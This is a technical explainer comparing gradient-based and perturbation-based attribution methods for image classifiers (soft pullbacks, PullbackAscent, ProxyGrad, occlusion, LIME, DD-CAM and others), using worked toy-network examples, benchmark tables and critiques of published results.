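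The unsmoothed pathway gradient performs about as well as Grad-CAM, and its maps are much finer. With smoothing, it outperforms Grad-CAM in both retraining tests. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's results in these tests also benefit from its smooth maps. They did not smooth the plain gradient in the same way, so the final comparison in the table does not separate the benefit of the pathway from that of smoothness.

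## Soft gates in place of on-off masks

A ReLU's gate is 0 both for a unit just below its threshold and for one far below it, although a slight change to the image could open the first unit's gate. Satkiewicz and colleagues replace the on-off gate, in the backward pass only, with a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unit's input grows. Their preprint dates from 2025, and its latest revision, from 2026, contains a new evaluation on ImageNet.

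### Pullbacks and gradients

Let W_l be layer l's matrix for a given image, with its gates and pooling choices included, and let u be a vector with 1 at the chosen logit and 0 elsewhere. The pullback carries u back to the pixels through the transposed matrices:

ν(x) = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ … W_Lᵀ u.

The pullback treats these matrices as constants. A ReLU network's matrices are constant near the image anyway, so there the pullback equals the gradient.

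The pullback and the gradient differ for smooth activations such as GELU, which is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 1, the pullback multiplies the signal by Φ(1) = 0.84, while the gradient multiplies it by 1.08. On ordinary convolutional networks, only the softening makes these maps differ from gradient maps.

### The soft gate as an average over nearby images

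For a ReLU with input z, the soft gate is

Φ(z/τ),

where the temperature τ sets how gradually the gate opens. A unit exactly at its threshold gets 1/2, and as τ approaches zero the ordinary gate returns.

Satkiewicz and colleagues justify this formula as an average. Suppose that over images close to x, the unit's input Z follows a normal distribution with mean z and standard deviation σ. The share of those images for which the gate is open is then

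P(Z > 0) = P((Z − z)/σ > −z/σ) = Φ(z/σ).

With τ = σ, the soft gate equals the average gate. A single τ for the whole network implies that every unit's input varies by the same amount. Batch normalisation makes this more plausible because it puts the channels on a similar scale.

Extending the argument from one gate to the whole map also requires assuming that the gates vary independently. The backward pass multiplies the gates along each route, and without independence, the average of that product may not equal the product of the averages.

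In the worked network at (2, 1), c has an input of −1, so the default τ = 0.6 gives it a gate of about 0.05. The gates of p and q fall from 1 to 0.95, while those of a and b stay almost at 1. The gradient changes from (3, −5) to (2.72, −4.62).

| τ | Gate of c | Signal at the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | (3, −5) |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | (2.72, −4.62) |
| 2 | 0.31 | (0.79, −2.59) |
| 10 | 0.46 | (0.09, −0.92) |
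| Without limit | 0.50 | (0, −0.50) |

As τ grows without limit, every gate approaches 1/2 for every image, so the map's direction depends only on the weights and the chosen output. *Excitation Pullbacks*, an online demonstration of the method, describes the same two extremes, with a very low temperature approximating the noisy gradient and a very high one making the model linear.

The soft rule doesn't delete negative signals, so it avoids the step that makes guided backpropagation insensitive to the class. For the second output, y′ = 3p + q, the rule gives (2.72, −1.77) at τ = 0.6, and pixel 2 still counts less against y′ than against y.

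### What softening gains and loses at a border

The plain gradient changes abruptly at the border x₁ = x₂. The next table compares each signal, multiplied by the pixel values, with the effect of setting each pixel to zero.

| Image | Gradient × input | Soft version, τ = 0.6 | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9) | (6, −9.5) | (1.9, −5.6) | (0.3, −9.5) |
| (2, 2.1) | (0, −4.2) | (1.3, −5.6) | (0, −10.2) |

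The soft map hardly changes across the border, and its total squared error is smaller for both images. But at (2, 2.1) it wrongly gives pixel 1 a score of 1.3, although neither a small change to that pixel nor its removal affects the output. That score describes nearby images better than this one. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this drawback of smoothing the "explanation gap".

The soft rule also causes an error at the border because it multiplies gates as if they were independent. Units c and p lie on the same route, but no image with two positive pixels opens both gates. At (2, 2) the soft rule gives each a gate of 1/2, so a quarter of the signal passes through. The soft pullback there is (0.75, −2.75), while the average of the true gradients on the two sides is (1.5, −3.5). The signal through this impossible route accounts for the difference and halves the value for pixel 1. Units in a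 real network share many inputs, so their gates will often be correlated too, and the soft pullback only approximates the average it is meant to estimate.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also offer another argument for softening. They regard a feature as a direction that several units support together, and argue that in any one image some of those units fall just short of their thresholds. The ordinary gate removes those units' part of the feature, which fragments the map. This reasonably explains why soft maps look more coherent, but softening also changes what the map explains. A closed unit contributes nothing to the output for that image, so any score that passes through it describes what the unit would contribute if it were open.

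### Max pooling and the change to the software

Max pooling has its own on-off choice, since the backward pass returns the whole signal to the largest value in each window. The soft version divides the signal among all the values z_i in the window, in the proportions

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

With the default pooling temperature of 0.3, the backward pass through a window holding 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 sends 63% of the signal to the first position, 32% to the second and about 2% to each of the others, while the forward pass still outputs 1.

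In the software library PyTorch, the programmer can write a ReLU whose backward function multiplies the arriving signal by Φ(z/τ). An alternative uses an operation, here called stop, that returns a value unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass:

output = stop(ReLU(z)) + A − stop(A),  A = z · stop(Φ(z/τ)).

In the forward pass, the two copies of A cancel and leave ReLU(z). In the backward pass, only the middle A has a derivative, which is the soft gate. Satkiewicz and colleagues replace the ReLU and max-pooling modules of a pretrained network with versions of this kind, then compute the gradient of the logit as usual, with no need to retrain the network.

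### PullbackAscent

PullbackAscent applies the soft pullback repeatedly. It moves the image a short distance in the direction of the pullback, runs the network on the new image, and takes the next step from there:

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · ν̃(x_t)/‖ν̃(x_t)‖,

where ν̃ is the soft pullback. After K steps, the total change x_K − x serves as the map. The defaults are K = 5 and α = 20, a step that would change each colour value of a 224 × 224 image by about 0.05 if it were spread evenly.

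Two steps of length 0.5 move the worked network's input from (2, 1) to about (2.52, 0.15), and the output rises from 1 to 3.9 and then to 6.8. The map is this change in the input, (0.52, −0.85). The sum of its entries has no fixed relation to the original output of 1.

Unlike a single masked backward pass, PullbackAscent recomputes the gates at each step, so it can account for the image moving into a neighbouring linear region of the network. On photographs, the changed image often shows recognisable features of the target class. Satkiewicz and colleagues show photographs moved towards "mosque", "mud turtle" or "sidewinder" in ten steps, with features that look clearer than those from the same steps along the gradient.

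These images show what the network associates with a class, but they are weaker evidence of what it used in the original photograph. PullbackAscent can add patterns as well as reveal them, and it has no equivalent of Wagner and colleagues' block against false evidence. If a photograph contains no mosque, a map towards "mosque" shows how to add one, so the target class should be one that the image plausibly contains evidence for.

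### A constant slope for closed units

A simpler backward-only change gives every closed unit the same small gate, s, and leaves open units at 1. This is the derivative of a leaky ReLU, an activation that multiplies negative inputs by s instead of replacing them with zero. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) call this method ProxyGrad in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*. With s = 0.075, the worked network's gradient becomes about (2.8, −4.8), close to the soft pullback. The main difference is that ProxyGrad uses the same gate for inputs of −1 and −100, whereas the soft gate is almost zero at −100. ProxyGrad also keeps the gate at 1 for units that are barely open.

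Its purpose is activation maximisation, the search for an image that produces the highest possible output for a class. A plain gradient search has trouble with closed units, because they send back no signal that could open them. Leaky ReLUs restore a signal but can trap the search. Linse and colleagues illustrate this with a one-pixel function,

f(x) = L(x) + L(−0.2x),

where L is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 and x runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white). White gives the maximum. For a black pixel, however, the derivative is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the search keeps the pixel black. With a slope of 0.3 in the backward pass only, the derivative becomes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the search moves towards white. The altered derivative is wrong about the immediate effect of the step, but it leads to the better solution.

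They then generated images for the classes of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. After 10 steps of equal length, the class output averaged about 50 with ProxyGrad and 40 with the ordinary gradient. After 500 steps, the averages were about 330 and 300. Using leaky ReLUs in both passes gave lower outputs on the original network than the ordinary gradient did. This supports changing only the backward pass, since a new forward activation alters the function the search is meant to maximize.

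Too high a slope removes the benefit. At s = 0.3, the images for "poncho" and other classes unrelated to animals turned into something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues suspect that a group of face-processing units dominates the backward signal. Soft gates could fail in the same way, because a signal that passes through too many closed units may reflect what the network contains in general more than what the chosen class requires.

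ProxyGrad's results independently support the idea that an altered backward pass can give a better direction for large changes. They don't test attribution maps, because a high class output for a generated image doesn't show which pixels mattered in a photograph.

### Results on ImageNet

Satkiewicz and colleagues ran their tests on an 11-layer VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet-50, and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), whose attention layers mix information between positions using weights computed from the image. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and the mosaics for the Focus score.

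Among the five main metrics, monotonicity correlation is the rank correlation between the total size of the scores in a group of pixels and how much the output varies when those pixels take random values. Max sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly. Each cell below gives the figure for the gradient first and the soft pullback second. The gradient figures are the soft pullback's means plus the reported mean differences.

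| Score | ResNet-50 | VGG | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 / 6.0 | 100.1 / 16.3 | 8.9 / 6.3 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.62 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Max sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.95 / 0.12 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 1.03 / 1.07 |

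Every score improves on the two convolutional networks, and infidelity falls by a factor of 14 on ResNet-50 and 6 on VGG. On PVT, the gains are small and two scores get worse. The PVT results reflect the difference between the pullback and the gradient, not the effect of soft gates, because the default temperatures of 1 leave GELU's own gate and the attention weights unsoftened.

Satkiewicz and colleagues made the same comparison for three other pairs of methods. The first pair is PullbackAscent and the same procedure with the gradient. The second averages each kind of map over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, and the third averages over noise in both the image and the weights, as in FusionGrad. All four pairs, tested on three networks with five metrics, give 60 paired comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely on the side of the pullback in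 46 of them and on the side of the gradient in seven. The remaining seven are inconclusive.

| Metric | Improvements out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Infidelity | 12 |
| Focus | 12 |
| Max sensitivity | 11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 6 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 5 |

For the convolutional networks alone, the pullback scores better in 33 of 40 comparisons. All seven exceptions are correlation scores of the noise-averaged versions. Averaging over noise may already provide much of the improvement that soft gates bring to these scores, although infidelity still improves substantially. On ResNet-50, the pullback lowers infidelity by 59 for the SmoothGrad pair and by 48 for the FusionGrad pair.

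The 46 wins are not independent evidence, because all 60 comparisons share the same images and networks. The intervals are also not corrected for the number of tests. Max sensitivity is the weakest evidence of fidelity, because soft gates are designed to change slowly. In the limit of infinite temperature, the worked network gives the map (0, −0.5) for every image, which has a perfect max sensitivity but contains no information about the image.

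### Similarity between maps for different classes

Satkiewicz and colleagues also report the correlation between the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen second class. On ResNet-50 it is 0.06 for the soft pullback and 0.21 for PullbackAscent. The soft pullback's correlation is also lower on VGG (0.06 versus 0.14) and PVT (0.01 versus 0.12).

The number of steps matters more than their length. On ResNet-50, PullbackAscent has a correlation of 0.01 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.21 after five. Shorter steps raise the correlation, to 0.26 for α = 5. Limits on pixel values affect long steps most, so they are unlikely to be its main cause. Satkiewicz and colleagues expect repeated steps to amplify weak but consistent components of a feature. Some of these components, such as the outline of the object in the photograph, may support both classes, which would make the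 maps more alike.

The reported averages don't show how similar a typical pair of maps is. The soft pullback's average of 0.06 has a standard deviation of 0.42, which is too large for absolute correlations with that average. The 0.06 appears to be the absolute value of a signed average, in which positive and negative correlations cancel. If so, the root-mean-square correlation is about 0.42 for the soft pullback and 0.28 for PullbackAscent, which reverses their order. PullbackAscent's maps for different classes would then be more consistently positively correlated, but not more similar overall.

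### Dependence on temperatures and test settings

The improvement doesn't require an exact temperature. On ResNet-50, the soft pullback's infidelity is 25.5 at a ReLU temperature of 0.3, 7.8 at 0.4, 6.0 at 0.6 and 6.6 at 1. Focus peaks near the default, while faithfulness correlation is slightly better at 0.4. On VGG, infidelity is lower at 1 (14.6) than at 0.6 (16.3), but the correlation scores are worse at 1.

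Pooling has a larger effect on stability. Lowering its temperature to near zero raises max sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.33 on ResNet-50 and from 0.21 to 0.56 on VGG, but improves VGG's infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1. Softening the pooling therefore makes VGG's maps much more stable but less accurate by the infidelity measure, so the two kinds of softening should be judged separately.

Metric settings can change the ranking far more. A February 2026 version of the preprint used Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. On ResNet-50, it reported an infidelity of about 366,000 for PullbackAscent, 598 for the gradient and 65 for the soft pullback. In the latest version, PullbackAscent's infidelity is 5.4, the lowest of the three.

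The main reason is probably that the latest version multiplies each map by its best-fitting constant before computing infidelity. This correction is sensible because the size of a PullbackAscent map depends on the chosen step length. It also makes the comparison with the gradient stricter. In the worked network at (2, 1), infidelity over the three possible removals is 3.0 for gradient × input and 2.0 for its soft version. After rescaling, the figures are 1.26 and 1.20, so most of the soft version's apparent gain came from its smaller scores. The large gain on ResNet-50 is more convincing because it remains after rescaling.

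In the latest version, Satkiewicz and colleagues measure faithfulness correlation by removing patches instead of scattered single pixels, arguing that visual evidence usually covers an area. The soft pullback's score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.10 in February to 0.39, though the change of data set may also have contributed. Patches suit a method whose maps are locally coherent. Satkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that every choice of perturbation favours some kind of map, and interpret the scores as fidelity under their own protocol.

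The soft map also leaves out biases. The stated reason is that a bias mainly affects which gates open and has no direction of its own in the image. This reason suits a map meant to show a direction, but not one meant to account for the output. In the worked network, giving unit p a bias of 1 raises the output to 4, but the soft map multiplied by the pixels changes only to (5.70, −4.76), which sums to 0.94. The gates cause part of this shortfall, since the sum is 0.81 instead of 1 even without any bias.

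All the published scores for soft pullbacks come from Satkiewicz and colleagues, who also chose the metrics, adapted the metrics' settings and developed the method on smaller sets of validation images. There appears to be no independent test. A useful one would fix the temperatures before choosing the images, and would compare soft pullbacks with DMBP and Grad-CAM on the insertion score, which is not among the six metrics.

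## Masked backward passes against running the network again

Most of the masked methods so far run the network once and keep the gates from that run. The main alternatives change the image or some intermediate features, run the network again and record the new output. They usually take much more computation. They also measure something different, even for a single unit.

### A unit's share and the effect of removing it

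For the image (2, 1), the backward pass assigns unit b in the worked network a contribution of −15, the product of its output (3) and its signal (−5). Setting b to zero and running the network again raises the network's output from 1 to 12, so the effect of b is −11. As before, the two values differ because q switches off in the rerun but not in the backward pass.

| Unit | Credit from the backward pass | Effect of removing it and rerunning |
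|---|---|---|
| a | 16 | 7 |
| b | −15 | −11 |
| p | 3 | 3 |
| q | −2 | −2 |

The figures for p and q agree because no gate comes after them. For a and b, they agree only if the change is small. As b falls from 3 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 6, which matches the signal of −5. When b reaches 2, q closes, and the output then rises by 3 instead of 5 for each unit b falls, reaching 12 when b is zero.

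The credit of −15 is the right number for explaining how the network arrived at this output, because the credits of a and b add up to the output, 1, whereas their removal effects add up to −4. Someone who plans to prune b, or wants to know what the network would do without the feature b detects, needs its removal effect of −11. The backward pass is enough to predict the effect of weakening b by up to a third.

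The same choice applies to pixels. Rerunning the network shows what it does with the altered input, although that input may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time with a fixed value and scores the region by how far the logit falls. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that covering every pixel separately can take several hours per image, and that the usual compromise is to cover patches of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only about 530 non-overlapping patches of the larger size. Using these patches saves time but gives less detail, since each score covers up to 100 pixels.

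RISE hides many random parts of the image at once. It runs the network on N masked images and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. Each run therefore contributes to the scores of many pixels. The random choice of masks adds noise to the map, and this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

LIME also uses random masks, but fits a linear model to the results. It first divides the image into segments of similar colour, called superpixels, and then runs the network with random sets of them hidden. If z_j is 1 when segment j is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME looks for the coefficients φ that make

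φ₀ + Σ φ_j z_j

as close as possible to the network's outputs. The coefficients are the scores. LIME's fit usually favours explanations with few nonzero coefficients. KernelSHAP fits the same linear form but weights the masks so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

With only two pixels, we can try all four masks. If black replaces each hidden pixel, the network in the worked example outputs 0 with both pixels hidden, 6 with only pixel 1 visible, −2 with only pixel 2 visible and 1 with both visible.

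| Method | Map for the image (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (6, −5) |
| Occlusion | (3, −5) |
| RISE, using the raw output | (3.5, −0.5) |
| Linear fit, all masks weighted equally | (4.5, −3.5) |

RISE makes pixel 2 look almost neutral, although removing it raises the output by 5. This is because RISE averages the outputs with the pixel visible, (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, but doesn't subtract the average with it hidden, (0 + 6)/2 = 3. Subtracting that average gives −3.5, the score from the linear fit. A zero in a RISE map therefore has no special meaning, and only the differences between pixels are informative.

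All four maps rank pixel 1 higher, but the sizes of their scores differ. On larger problems, the rankings from such methods often differ too. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace many such differences to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference image or the distribution of the masks.

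### Searching for the best mask

One can search for the mask with the largest effect instead of trying random masks. An early method by Fong and Vedaldi balanced the network's output against penalties for the mask's size and roughness. Different penalty weights gave different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the mask's size instead. For a given share of the image, they look for the smooth mask that gives the highest logit when that share stays visible and the rest is blurred. To enforce the size, they sort the mask's values and penalise any departure from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. They repeat the search for six sizes from 5% to 80%, then choose the smallest mask whose image scores at least as high as the original.

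This definition has the advantage that it sets in advance what makes a region important. Fong and colleagues contrast it with most backward rules, whose designers produce a map and then check whether it highlights anything useful. They also argue that one such mask describes a family of alterations, because no smaller mask gives an equally high output. That conclusion holds only for masks as smooth as theirs, and only if the search has found the best mask at each size.

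An extremal mask can raise the output above its original value. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. In the worked network, an extremal mask limited to half the image keeps pixel 1, and the output rises from 1 to 6. The mask shows which part of the image is enough for a high score, but not how strongly pixel 2 counts against the class.

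### Removing features instead of pixels

Score-CAM uses the channels of a late convolutional layer as masks. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by the result and runs the network. The resulting class score becomes the channel's weight in the final map. Ablation-CAM instead sets one channel to zero at a time and measures how much the logit falls. It needs to rerun only the layers above that channel.

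*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of channels that preserves the predicted class by itself. It applies delta debugging, a method programmers use to cut a long input down to the part that makes a program fail. The algorithm splits the channels into two groups and sets one group to zero. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group and continues with the rest. If removing either group changes the class, it splits the channels more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining channel would change the class. It then weights each remaining channel by how much the logit falls when that channel is removed.

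In a network like ResNet-50, the last channels pass through an average and one fully connected layer, so their contributions to each logit add up. Khadka and colleagues therefore test each channel once, in sequence, and state that the result has the same guarantee, but this does not hold in general. Suppose a class leads its only rival by −3 + 2 − 4 + 6 = 1, where −3 comes from the biases and the other numbers from three channels. Removing the first channel would make the lead −1, so the algorithm keeps it. Removing the second raises the lead to 5, so the algorithm discards it. Removing the third would again make the lead −1, so the algorithm keeps it too. The first channel is now unnecessary, because the lead would be 3 without it, but the algorithm doesn't test it again.

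Rerunning such a network also adds no information about individual channels. No gate follows them, so the effect of removing a channel equals its gradient times its activation, as for p and q in the worked network. One backward pass gives this product for every channel. DD-CAM adds the choice of a subset, but it took about 64 times as long as Grad-CAM on three networks of this type and 166 times as long on three VGGs, whose several fully connected layers make the channels interact.

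The gain from this extra work varies. On the networks with a single fully connected layer, keeping only the highlighted parts of the image lowered the network's confidence by 13.9% on average with DD-CAM and 15.3% with Grad-CAM. The difference was larger on 1,000 chest X-rays, where the overlap between the map and a radiologist's box (intersection over union) was 0.26 for DD-CAM, 0.18 for the next best method and 0.06 for Grad-CAM. But radiologists' boxes show where the disease is, which may not be the area the network used.

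### Averaging gradients over many images

Repeated-gradient methods also run the network on altered images, but compute a gradient for each instead of comparing outputs. Integrated gradients moves in m small steps from a reference image x′ to the real image x. The score of pixel i is

(x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).

With enough steps, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the map is complete. The path matters because the gradient at x describes only one linear region, while the path from the reference x′ to x may cross many.

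In a ReLU network without biases, however, a straight path from a black image crosses no boundaries between linear regions. Scaling the whole image by a positive factor leaves every gate unchanged, so all m gradients are the same and the map equals gradient × input. For the worked network this is (6, −5), whatever the number of steps. With an all-zero reference, the extra steps can therefore be worthwhile only if the network has biases. A different reference can make the path cross other regions, but the map then explains the change in output from that reference instead of from black.

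SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k).

SmoothGrad needs no reference image, but the user must choose the strength of the noise. The soft pullback saves computation by replacing SmoothGrad's sampling with a formula, but the formula treats the gates as independent, which causes an error at the border x₁ = x₂ in the worked network. SmoothGrad avoids this error because every noisy copy of the input has a consistent set of gates.

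### What each method requires

Unless noted otherwise, the table counts the full runs needed to produce one map of a 224 × 224 image. An explanation doesn't update the weights, so a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. K is the number of channels in the chosen layer.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | None |
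| Soft pullback | 1 | 1 | Temperatures |
| Map of one channel (CRP) | 1 | 1 | Channel, LRP rules |
| Pathway gradient, quick measure | 1 | 2 | Share of units kept |
| PullbackAscent, 5 steps | 5 | 5 | Step length, temperatures |
| SmoothGrad | n | n | Noise level, n |
| Integrated gradients | m | m | Reference image, m |
| DMBP | 1 | 400 masked, plus their derivatives with respect to the masks | Starting masks, number of steps |
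| LPR, R rounds | 2R + 1 | R with the learned rule, plus the derivatives of the loss | Replacement value, mask shape |
| FGVis, S steps | S + 1 | S | Reference image, mask penalty |
| Occlusion, single pixels | 50,177 | 0 | Replacement value |
| Occlusion, 10 × 10 patches | About 530 | 0 | Replacement value, patch size |
| RISE, LIME | N | 0 | Replacement value, mask distribution, N |
| Extremal perturbations, six sizes | 9,600 | 9,600 | Blur, smoothness |
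| Score-CAM | K + 1 | 0 | Layer |
| DD-CAM | 1, plus partial runs: about K for ResNet-50, up to about K² for a VGG | 0 | Layer |

The figure of 9,600 for extremal perturbations comes from 1,600 steps for each of six masks. DMBP also has to differentiate its 400 masked passes, which takes at least as much computation as the passes themselves and brings its total into the same range as occlusion with 10 × 10 patches.

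A graphics card can process many of RISE's masked images in parallel because none depends on another. The steps of DMBP, LPR and extremal perturbations must run in order because each starts from the mask the previous one produced. For a backward pass, the software must also keep every layer's gates in memory, while in a forward pass it can discard each layer's output once the next layer is finished.

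Occlusion, RISE and LIME need only the network's outputs, so they work on a model behind an online service. A backward pass needs the weights and software that can differentiate the network. Score-CAM and DD-CAM need internal activations but no gradients.

A single backward pass needs no replacement value, which removes one source of disagreement. However, multiplying the gradient by the pixels brings back a reference value, zero.

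### Measured times

Researchers have published running times for some of these methods, on different graphics cards.

| Method | Work | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 images, ResNet-50 | RTX 4050 | 0.064 s |
| Soft pullback | 10 images, ResNet-50 | RTX 4050 | 0.097 s |
| SmoothGrad | 10 images, ResNet-50 | RTX 4050 | 2.6 s |
| Integrated gradients | 10 images, ResNet-50 | RTX 4050 | 9.4 s |
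| CRP, leading channels | 1 image, VGG-16 | Titan RTX | Under 1 s |
| CRP, all 512 channels of a layer | 1 image, VGG-16 | Titan RTX | 8 s |
| LPR | 1 image | GTX 1080 Ti | About 3 s |
| DMBP | 1 image | RTX 2080 Ti | About 20 s |

Only the first four rows can be compared directly, because Satkiewicz and colleagues measured them on one machine. The soft pullback took about 50% longer than the gradient, probably because the standard backward functions are better optimised than its custom ones. SmoothGrad took about 40 times as long as the gradient, and integrated gradients about 150 times. These ratios depend on the number of samples and on how the software groups them. PullbackAscent's running time grows in proportion to its number of steps, which suggests it would take about half a second for ten images with the default five steps.

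The remaining rows come from three other cards, and the networks differ as well. Dividing DMBP's 20 seconds per image by the gradient's 0.0064 would give a factor of about 3,000, but that factor would reflect differences in hardware and code as well as in method. Comparing LPR with DMBP has the same problem, although LPR was quicker on an older card. A fair test would run both on one machine and stop each when its map no longer improves.

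Published warnings about running time can also go out of date. A forward and a backward pass through ResNet-50 together take 0.0064 seconds on the RTX 4050, so occluding every pixel would take at most five and a half minutes, not several hours. Occlusion with 10 × 10 patches would take at most three and a half seconds.

Fixed rules, channel masks and soft gates therefore take little enough compute to apply to every image in a large collection. Learned masks lose this advantage. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that DMBP is slower than other gradient-based methods, but say they aimed for accurate maps rather than fast ones. That is a reasonable choice for a few important images, but it makes the case for DMBP depend on fidelity, because a user who can spend 20 seconds per image usually has time to run the network again.

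### How much a masked run can reveal

Taking fewer samples makes a perturbation method faster, but below some number the explanation becomes unreliable whatever the algorithm. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) derives such a limit for methods like LIME and KernelSHAP by treating each masked run, or query, as a use of a noisy communication channel, with the unknown explanation as the message.

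Suppose that k of the image's d segments matter and the rest do not. To find the right ones, the method has to identify one set among all possible sets of k segments, which requires

H = log₂(number of sets of k segments out of d) ≈ k log₂(d/k)

bits of information. If a single query supplies at most C bits about the explanation, T queries supply at most TC, so T must be at least H/C. When a method keeps trying to extract more than C bits per query, Karakaya and Ercetin prove that its probability of error approaches 1 as T grows, however it chooses the masks or analyses the outputs. Explanations that give every segment its own score need more, because the number of queries must then grow at least in proportion to d.

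If each query supplied one bit of information, finding the 5 important segments out of 50 would take at least 21 queries, and finding the important tenth of 50,176 pixels would take about 23,500. This explains why LIME works with segments, and why using smaller segments without adding queries can make an explanation worse.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the limit on simulated data with 12 features, of which 2 mattered. An exhaustive search over all pairs began to succeed at close to the predicted number of queries. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more, and an ordinary regression like KernelSHAP's needed the most. Between the predicted number and the number these regressions need, the outputs contain enough information, but the usual methods fail to extract it.

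Another test used a photograph of an astronaut and a made-up scoring function that summed the brightness of the face and added random noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the face well when the image was divided into far fewer than 150 segments, but poorly as the number of segments approached 300. This agrees with the theory, but a simpler explanation is that a linear regression on 300 results can't determine more than 300 coefficients. The method would therefore fail at about that point even if a better one could succeed.

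The limit also depends on how one models the network as a noisy channel. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same masked image, so the noise in the theory mostly stands for the network's departure from a linear function of the masks, which Karakaya and Ercetin treat as random. In simulations with interactions between features but no random noise, the regressions' error rate did not fall to zero. The worked network shows why. Its best linear fit, 0.75 + 4.5z₁ − 3.5z₂, misses each of the four outputs by 0.75, and more queries could not help because the fit already uses every possible one.

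A backward pass avoids the limit because it uses the weights directly instead of inferring their effect from outputs. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it returns 150,528 exact derivatives at once, while a forward pass returns one number per class. This is the main reason the two methods need different amounts of compute. However, the derivatives describe only the current linear region, so they can't replace running the network again to see what happens when a whole object is removed.

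### Switching off activations instead of painting over pixels

Other recent work still runs the network repeatedly but changes how it hides part of the image. ConvAD, an algorithm by Chanchal and colleagues, switches off units in the hidden area. It works with existing search methods, including LIME, and needs no retraining. It may improve the answers to queries but doesn't reduce their number, and each query still requires a forward pass plus a small calculation to update the mask at each layer.

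Like a backward mask, ConvAD acts on units, but it changes the forward pass, so later gates can open or close. Suppose it hides pixel 1 in the worked network and, as in the experiments, switches off only units with no visible input. In the published algorithm, the first layer still receives both pixels. Unit a switches off, but b stays at 3 because it also receives pixel 2. The output falls to −6, whereas painting pixel 1 black gives −2. The value of b still includes the hidden pixel, which is an extreme case of the leakage the researchers describe.

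Chanchal and colleagues tested whether an explanation survives a change of background, and also whether the pixels that suffice for one network suffice for another. ConvAD's pixel sets transferred up to 22% better than those from the other approaches. They also overlapped little with the sets found by painting over pixels, so they were not just larger versions of the same regions.

When the researchers pasted ConvAD's pixel sets onto other photographs instead of plain backgrounds, only about 20% kept their class at the strictest confidence setting. They suggest that the pasted pixels have to outweigh the photograph's own evidence for another class. ConvAD also loses a practical advantage of perturbation methods because it needs access to the inside of the network, and someone with that access could compute a backward pass as well. The current version works only for convolutional networks.

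### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers can plant a flaw in the network to compare the two families without using removal itself as the test. They train the network to respond to a known pattern and then check whether the explanation reveals it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such triggers in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution methods, including gradient methods and occlusion. The methods were given images that contained the triggers, which made the test easier, but they still often failed to identify them. Neither a backward pass nor a rerun is therefore a dependable way to find a hidden flaw.

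Achtibat and colleagues' user study of the black border also tested methods from both families. SHAP, which reruns the network, ranked between LRP and Grad-CAM, which use a backward pass. The differences were too small to favour either family.

No published test of this kind has covered DMBP or soft pullbacks. Such a test would suit them well, because the trigger's location is known and the result would not depend on a replacement value. It should include images where the trigger is visible but unrelated to the explained class. Otherwise, a method that highlights every conspicuous pattern would pass.
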